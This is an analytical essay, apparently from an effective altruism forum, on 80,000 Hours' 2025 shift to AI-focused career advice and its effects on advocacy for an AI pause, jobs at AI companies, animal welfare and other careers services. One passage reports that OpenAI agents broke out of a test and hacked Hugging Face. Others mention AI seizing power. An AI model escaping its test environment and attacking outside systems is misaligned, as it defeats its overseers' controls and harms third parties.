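Bowerman agreed that more time would be really useful but doubted that anyone could bring about an effective pause, and probably thought catastrophe less likely than Colbourn did. Koehler told Miller that a pause would probably help if everyone had to observe it, so working out how to achieve one fell within the new strategy. Koehler thought a pause might become possible in a crisis like the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments suddenly consider measures they would normally reject. But Koehler thought the world was unlikely to give up such a commercially exciting technology, and that trying to make it do so would be a bad strategy. Koehler also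 considered a solution to alignment far from guaranteed but "not that unlikely", and did not think a global treaty was essential.

Colbourn replied that a safe transition looked much harder than a pause, even if a pause was somewhat unlikely. Most effective altruists seemed to put the chance of catastrophe between 1% and 20%, and he thought nobody had properly justified their assumption that things would turn out fine by default. Even an AI aligned well enough to keep people alive at first might gradually take over their role in running the world. Bowerman had said there was no time to discuss the pros and cons of a pause, and does not appear to have answered this second comment. The lack of an answer weakens the organisation's case, since it was asking people to build careers on the assumption that the transition could go well.

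The two sides disagreed about how dangerous AGI would be and how much a campaign could achieve. The invented figures below show how these questions interact. The campaign's benefit, in percentage points of risk, is how much a pause would reduce risk multiplied by how much the campaign would raise the chance of a pause.

| Risk of catastrophe without and with a pause | Campaign raises the chance of a pause by | Benefit of the campaign | Benefit of the same effort in safety research |
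|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 20% | 1 point | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 90% and 20% | 0.05 points | 0.035 | 0.1 |
| 10% and 5% | 1 point | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| 10% and 5% | 0.05 points | 0.0025 | 0.2 |

With these figures, campaigning is better only for someone who thinks AGI is very dangerous and a pause is achievable. Someone who shares Miller's fears could still prefer safety research if they expect a campaign to fail. The table also presents campaigning and safety research as alternatives, although a pause would do little lasting good unless researchers used the time to make AI safer.

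Short timelines make the question more urgent, but Miller's argument doesn't depend on them. If a safe method is centuries away, AGI in 2060 would be about as dangerous as AGI in 2030.

### How the organisation moved towards slowing AI

By autumn 2026, the organisation was giving much more attention to ways of slowing AI down. In one podcast debate, Katja Grace argued that AI was more likely to seize power by itself, while Tom Davidson was comparably worried about people using it to do so. Both favoured slowing down. Davidson warned that a badly designed pause might let a president block most new models and approve the one that served the president's interests. He suggested relying on independent auditors whom the president could not fire.

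Another guest, Tom Milton, runs a company that builds tools for checking how AI chips are used. If the United States and China agreed to pause next month, he said, they could check each other's compliance only by shutting data centres down completely. Better tools would let existing models keep running during a pause, but Milton estimated that only about 50 engineers in the world were working on them. Koehler had said this sort of research was within scope, and a careers service could help a great deal by finding more engineers.

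Wiblin went further than Koehler. In a message to AI company staff, which 80,000 Hours summarised, he called pacing the development of the most advanced AI "unambiguously necessary". In November, he mentioned sabotaging Chinese projects as a last resort if China would not agree to a treaty. In September 2026, the 80,000 Hours site menu listed AI safety advocacy among its AI-focused career paths.

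This is much closer to Colbourn's position than the March 2025 replies were, but still quite different from Miller's, since Wiblin's proposed treaty would allow countries to develop superintelligence carefully. The change also fits Koehler's reasoning, because a pause had become easier to imagine. In 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a website for AI developers, and public concern rose sharply. Even so, Wiblin thought governments probably wouldn't slow AI meaningfully without another incident at least as shocking.

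People with quite different AI timelines can agree on some preparations. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought together Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if a global treaty might be necessary.

80,000 Hours might not be able to run the kind of campaign Miller wanted. When it advertised for a senior lawyer in autumn 2026, it said it didn't know how much policy-related work it could do as a British charity. Helping other organisations find campaigners is easier for it and closer to what it does well.

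### Should people work at AI companies?

Miller also accused 80,000 Hours of doing "a lot of harm" by encouraging young effective altruists to join AI companies and improve their safety culture. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI had all talked about the risks and hired effective altruists, but kept racing towards AGI. In Miller's view, the new staff had mainly made the companies look responsible.

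The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a similar case against joining. It argues that one more researcher is unlikely to improve the odds of a safe outcome much, even if they resist the pressures of the job. A researcher who did make an important discovery might have signed an agreement not to take it elsewhere.

The companies' behaviour since then fits Miller's account, but they might have been even more reckless without these staff. Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy" in 2023, and OpenAI and DeepMind produced similar policies within about a year, which is some evidence that the insiders helped. The policies count as progress only if they ever stop a company from doing something profitable and dangerous.

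80,000 Hours' formal advice is in its career review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), which gives the recommendation "it's complicated" and sharply distinguishes two kinds of jobs.

| Often worth considering | Usually best avoided |
|---|---|
| Technical safety research | Research and engineering to make models more powerful |
| Some AI governance research and advocacy | Product, marketing, sales and fundraising |
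| Designing policies for releasing models safely | Communications and design |
| Security, such as preventing the theft of models | General operations and human resources |

The main objection to the jobs on the right is that they speed up AI and leave less time to make it safe. 80,000 Hours advises against them unless the applicant trusts the company enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. It accepts that safety research can speed up AI too. Training models on human feedback, for example, made them easier to control but also more useful, and so more attractive to investors.

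The review also discusses a common defence of working on more powerful models for a while to gain experience. An anonymous adviser pointed out that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher would add only 1/6,000 to the field but might make a much larger difference to safety later. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning, because people could use it to justify unethical work, but doesn't rule it out. The argument is weaker for an organisation advising many people than for an individual, because 60 readers following the same advice would add 1% to the field.

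80,000 Hours is also sceptical of the excuse that someone else would do the job anyway. Companies pay high salaries because they are short of talented people, so a good recruit probably makes a difference. This supports part of Miller's charge, since any readers who took the wrong kind of job would have done real harm.

The review discloses a possible conflict of interest in a note. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, and is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who owns shares in the company. Nothing in the review suggests that this influenced the advice, and it criticises OpenAI mostly for well-documented events. But it repeats an outside rating that put Anthropic ahead of its competitors on safety.

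### What has changed in that advice since 2025?

The review's last substantial update was in August 2024, seven months before the announcement. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) explained that events over the previous year had made the organisation more concerned about such jobs. These included the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and the departure of several senior safety staff who felt the company had not supported them. Later edits have been smaller, such as the addition of a link to *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), an essay about moving to a job designing the character of Anthropic's AI models.

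The organisation's newer material is more demanding. In autumn 2026 Wiblin asked all staff at AI companies to reassess whether their current role was their best opportunity to help, and to move if it wasn't. He thought work on more powerful models looked worse than before, especially if it hastened self-improving AI, and that purely commercial work needed less and less help.

Wiblin also wanted more staff to speak up inside the companies. The career review treats influence over a company's culture as a bonus that probably shouldn't be a big reason to take a job. Wiblin gave it much more weight, arguing that companies competing fiercely for talent have to care what their staff think. He also described obstacles to speaking up, noting that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers on evidence he considered weak or nonexistent, and that Google DeepMind had asked staff to sign contracts barring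 them for life from criticising Google.

In *What should you do next?*, an advice page for people at AI companies, 80,000 Hours tells them they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained some commitments. Jade Leung left and became chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo left and co-wrote *AI 2027*.

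Two of these three examples are therefore about what people did after leaving, as is the case of the Anthropic researcher whose resignation made headlines. They suggest that time inside a company can be valuable because it gives someone knowledge and credibility to use elsewhere. This doesn't fully answer Miller, because the companies benefit from such people's work until they leave, and most staff never become influential critics. To test the charge properly, 80,000 Hours would need to find out how many of its readers joined AI companies, what jobs they did, and what would have gone differently without them.

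Safety researchers also now have more alternatives to working at an AI company. Coefficient Giving offers new AI safety nonprofits $200,000 to $2 million before they have any results, according to 80,000 Hours, and says founders are harder to find than money. Talented researchers who might once have needed a company job to do serious safety work therefore have less reason to accept its drawbacks, though access to the newest models is still an advantage.

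### Human control and animal suffering

Miller mainly feared that people would lose control of AI. Maxtandy feared that if people kept control, they would go on eating animals. Fenwick replied to Maxtandy that the strategy already covered the danger of locking in harmful values.

Whether survival is good on Maxtandy's view depends on how likely a good future is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that extinction is worth 0, a good future 100, and a future with vast animal suffering −300.

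| Chance that a surviving civilisation has a good future | Average value of survival | Gain from raising that chance by one percentage point |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −60 | 4 |
| 75% | 0 | 4 |
| 90% | 60 | 4 |

Preventing extinction is good in the last row and harmful in the first, but improving the values of the people in charge helps in all three rows if civilisation survives. Fenwick's reply is therefore strong only if 80,000 Hours puts substantial effort into values, rather than just including them in principle. The example also generously assumes that extinction caused by AI would spare animals, when an AI that had escaped human control might cause a great deal of suffering of its own.

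Another commenter, CB, pointed out that most of the individuals AGI affects will be animals, and that companies were already using AI to make factory farming more efficient. CB said that some people in AI safety seemed to consider only humans, while others assumed that an aligned AI would treat animals well by default. That assumption is doubtful, since an AI that did what most people wanted would presumably help them produce cheap meat.

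80,000 Hours still gives these concerns some attention. Its website has profiles of factory farming, the moral status of digital minds, and "s-risks", which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. In July 2026 it stopped listing senior jobs in animal welfare, except those that combine AI and animals. But its May 2026 strategy did not include the treatment of animals among its priority risks.

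## What happened to career advice for people choosing other causes?

When 80,000 Hours narrowed its focus, people drawn to other causes stood to lose a careers service, and effective altruism stood to lose one of its main sources of new members. 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025 cites the 2024 EA Survey of people in the movement, in which 59% of respondents said 80,000 Hours was important in getting them involved, a higher share than for any other factor. In the same survey, 34% named it among the largest influences on their ability to do good, second only to personal connections.

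### Would fewer people find effective altruism?

Respondents could name several factors, so the 59% figure doesn't mean most of them would have stayed away without 80,000 Hours. In the comments on the announcement by 80,000 Hours and Bowerman, Romain Barbe warned that the movement could lose a smaller share of its new supporters, 13.5%, if the organisation took on a narrow AI brand. Håkon Harnes pointed out that many people join through global health or animal welfare, which they find easier to grasp, and become interested in AI only later. zdgroff noted that existential risk was not the top cause for most effective altruists, and that about 30% said they would not have got involved if the movement hadn't focused on their top cause.

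Chana Messinger called the likely loss of newcomers "definitely a hit", but thought the change was worth it. Arden Koehler was less sure how large the loss would be, but agreed that 80,000 Hours would miss people it could have reached with material on more causes, and found it "plausible" that its audience would shrink. Both thought AI risk had become less abstract, and Messinger wondered whether a general guide to doing good might soon seem out of touch if it contained little about AI.

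Koehler also argued that a smaller audience could do more good, because some careers have far more impact than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a broad service leads 50 people into AI careers and 50 into other causes, while a narrow one leads 80 into AI and 10 into other causes. The narrow service gains 30 AI careers and loses 40 others, so it does more good overall if an AI career does over a third more good than one of the others. 80,000 Hours thinks the difference is much larger. But if many people come to AI through other causes, as Barbe did, the narrow service might not gain any AI careers.

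When Nick Laing raised this loss, Bowerman replied that 80,000 Hours existed to help solve the world's most pressing problems, and "not to get people into EA". Laing answered that it played an enormous role in bringing people into EA, whatever its purpose.

Earlier survey data somewhat support the more hopeful view. According to the *EA Survey 2022*, 80,000 Hours was especially important for people who had got involved in effective altruism since 2016, when it first formally ranked AI above all other causes. Putting AI first evidently didn't stop it attracting people to the movement, though it was still publishing new material on other causes in those years.

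### What did university groups do?

The change quickly affected university groups, because many of their members haven't chosen a cause. The groups run "fellowships", short introductory courses on effective altruism. At the University of Chicago, Noah Birnbaum and the other organisers asked everyone who finished the course to apply for a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. Birnbaum expected to stop doing this and did not yet know where to send people instead.

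henryj, a former organiser of the same group, explained what it would lose. The chance of personal advice was "a powerful carrot", even though few students got a call, and the application itself made them think carefully about their plans.

Other commenters suggested replacements. The introductory course at akash's group already required students to have two career conversations. The first was informal. For the second, they filled in a worksheet adapted from one by 80,000 Hours and then talked for up to an hour with a mentor of their choice. This suits questions about internships or graduate school, but a student mentor is unlikely to know many employers. Jess Binksmith of 80,000 Hours suggested giving students a list of advisers to choose from and continuing to use the organisation's career guide, with a warning about its focus.

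Some people need other advice even though they agree with 80,000 Hours about AI. A commenter called huw thought AI safety work was probably a good idea but expected it to "totally fry my nerves", and asked whether the organisation could recommend other services to people in that position. Koehler said 80,000 Hours had written nothing official on the subject, but that such concerns were one reason it didn't recommend AI work to everyone.

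Organisers also discussed the question in a separate thread, *Should EA group organisers still recommend 80k advising*. Huon Porteous, who ran the advising team, said it still had useful advice for people considering the organisation's other top problems, including animal welfare, though they faced a higher bar. Porteous thought the application was worth ten minutes of most people's time. It asks which problems applicants consider most pressing and which careers they have in mind, which are useful questions for anyone planning a career. But Porteous had once been turned down while running a university group, and knew that rejections could make people lose momentum in their job search.

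Another commenter advised organisers to recommend the calls only to students who were leaning towards AI or seemed well suited to it. The commenter also said the advisers would discuss only AI careers, which Porteous's answer contradicts. The advice was still reasonable for undecided students. At the 2024 rate of 14 calls per 100 applications, a group that sent 20 students could expect about three to get a call, even before the bar for getting one rose.

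There is little evidence of what groups did next. In mid-2026, an organiser of the Cambridge group wrote that the group sent people to different job boards depending on their interests. The organiser found it awkward to recommend several boards in one conversation, but was considering recommending three of them to almost everyone.

### How did the Centre for Effective Altruism respond?

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) was the obvious candidate to take over career advice for other causes. The day after the announcement, Oscar Howie wrote on CEA's behalf that 80,000 Hours left "big shoes to fill" and that CEA might take on some of its work. Ula Zarosa then asked Zachary Robinson, CEA's chief executive, whether CEA should quickly create a job board, articles and an advice service for all causes, perhaps using code and content from 80,000 Hours.

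Robinson wanted these services to exist but did not think CEA should run them for the time being. CEA already faced difficult choices about what to work on, and it had no significant staff or infrastructure for career advice. Robinson hoped that Probably Good, a careers service covering many causes, would take on much of the work. He also mentioned the EA Opportunity Board, a list of openings that CEA had recently started running.

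Three days later, *Stewardship* (Robinson and Howie, 2025) set out CEA's strategy for the next two years. CEA would keep its principles-first approach and would not become an AI organisation. Robinson had committed CEA to this approach the year before, so it was not a reaction to 80,000 Hours. CEA planned to recruit more people to effective altruism, improve the movement's reputation and find more sources of funding. It had cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24%, in 2024, and Robinson and Howie warned that it could not do everything the movement needed. But it had hired more than 20 people that same year, so it decided not to offer career advice partly because it had other priorities, and not only because its resources were limited.

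Chris Leong saw a tension in the plan. Leong argued that a movement that wants people to understand its principles has fewer potential members than one that only asks them to care about a cause, and that it can teach them better if it grows slowly. But if AI safety was drawing talented people away from the wider movement, Leong added, effective altruism would have to recruit faster to stay healthy.

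CEA also favors some causes over others. Another commenter quoted CEA's estimate that about half of its cause-specific material concerned existential risk, especially from AI and pandemics, compared with 20% for global development and 15% for animal welfare. Most of CEA's money came from Open Philanthropy's global catastrophic risks team, which also funds 80,000 Hours. CEA offers newcomers a broader introduction than 80,000 Hours does, but still emphasizes the same risks.

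CEA's programmes grew quickly in 2025 after two years of moderate decline. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) counts people by how deeply they are involved.

| Level of involvement | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring effective altruism | 47,000 | 58,000 |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 |
| In a high-impact job after recent contact with CEA | about 2,250 | about 2,700 |

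University groups kept attracting students after 80,000 Hours changed its focus. The number of students completing introductory fellowships rose from about 650 to 700 at groups in CEA's main support programme, and from 113 to 235 at a smaller set of universities that get more intensive help, although CEA was also supporting more groups. CEA also began offering some career advice through a four-day online course for people who want to change careers.

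### Who took over the work?

In March 2025 Conor Barnes said that 80,000 Hours' job board would concentrate on existential risk, Probably Good's on global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers' on animals. He thought a single board for all causes might not be worth the effort.

Probably Good grew the most. It stopped its advice programme and restarted it almost from scratch with two new advisers. By May 2026 it had held more than 500 calls and helped more than 85 people move into careers it considers impactful, according to its *We grew ~10x last year* (2026). It described the second figure as 17 times the previous period's, which implies that it helped only about five people in that period. When someone asked whether to apply to it or to 80,000 Hours, Probably Good recommended both.

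| | 80,000 Hours in 2024 | Probably Good by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advice calls | 1,317 | more than 500 since it restarted |
| Clicks on job listings | 961,519 | more than 150,000 a year |
| Newsletter subscribers | 562,535 | more than 13,000 |

Probably Good is still much smaller than 80,000 Hours, but 80,000 Hours withdrew only part of its service. A 20% cut from the 1,507 advice calls 80,000 Hours held in 2023 is about 300 calls a year. If Probably Good's 500 calls took place after spring 2025, it was holding more than 400 a year, enough to make up for the cut. But Probably Good probably didn't replace everything that people interested in other causes had lost, because 80,000 Hours was also giving more of its remaining calls to people interested in AI.

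By Barnes's figures, 12% of the 80,000 Hours job board's users click on other jobs at least as often as on AI-related ones. If jobs in other causes also received 12% of the board's clicks in 2024, they would have received about 115,000, fewer than Probably Good's board now gets in a year. But some of Probably Good's clicks are presumably on AI jobs, and interest in other causes may have been greater in 2024.

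People who want to work in animal advocacy already had a specialist service. Animal Advocacy Careers (2025) helped 26 people into jobs in the field in 2024 and listed more than 1,000 openings. These figures predate the announcement, so they show only how large the service was when 80,000 Hours stepped back. High Impact Professionals, which advises experienced people, estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025. It may have become more useful since 80,000 Hours stopped listing senior jobs in several other causes.

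CEA eventually built a job board for all causes, which Barnes had doubted was needed. It had taken over the EA Opportunity Board in January 2025, before the announcement, because the board would otherwise have ended. The board then listed what CEA called "anything short of a full-time role", including internships, volunteering and part-time work. In April 2026 CEA added full-time jobs, many of them supplied by 80,000 Hours and Probably Good. Monthly visitors rose from about 1,500 at the start of 2025 to about 7,900 in mid-2026, and the share who clicked through to a job rose from 32% to 45% after the full-time listings appeared.

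New research and a large audience have proved harder to replace. Probably Good's newsletter has about one subscriber for every 43 that 80,000 Hours had in 2024. The 80,000 Hours podcast could also bring a neglected subject to many people at once. A listener called Forumite thought that an episode with Meghan Barrett on insects had been "super influential". Forumite suggested letting other groups make episodes for the podcast's feed, with 80,000 Hours free to reject any that weren't good enough. Luisa Rodriguez replied but did not take up the idea. The arrangement would have let other causes reach the podcast's audience for much less staff time than making the episodes in-house.

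### Did the decision cause these changes?

The new full-time listings on CEA's board are most clearly connected to the decision. In *The EA Opportunities Board now has full time roles*, the employee who runs the board wrote that its earlier role dated from when 80,000 Hours covered full-time jobs "across cause areas equally". 80,000 Hours' old board was less balanced than that, but the change there was clearly one reason to reconsider what CEA's board should offer. Another reason was demand, since visitors asked for full-time work more than any other kind in a survey with more than 800 responses. About 48% of visitors weren't using other popular boards such as those of 80,000 Hours and Probably Good, so CEA was also reaching people those boards did not.

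Probably Good had begun growing for other reasons. In late 2024, Coefficient Giving gave it a grant to expand. By 25 March 2025, five days after the announcement, it had said it was restarting its advice service. That was too soon for the decision to have been the main cause. Referrals from 80,000 Hours and university groups may have helped it grow later. Its application form asks people how they heard about the service, so it could publish how many came through those referrals.

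CEA attributes its growth largely to its own work, such as sending more emails about its conferences and moving one of them to New York. Its figures count people who use its programmes and don't measure what caused them to join. They could also rise while fewer newcomers arrive elsewhere. Suppose 1,000 people would normally join the movement in a year, and 590 of them would name 80,000 Hours as important. If a tenth of those 590 didn't join, the movement would lose 59 people, or about 6% of its recruits, which would be easy to miss when CEA's programmes were growing by 20% to 25%.

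A later EA Survey would be better evidence, but the most recent published results, including those in Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, are from 2024. The next survey could compare people who joined after March 2025 with those who joined earlier. If fewer of the newer members named 80,000 Hours and more named Probably Good or CEA, other organisations would probably have taken over some of its role. The survey would not count people who visited 80,000 Hours' AI-focused website, left, and never heard of effective altruism.
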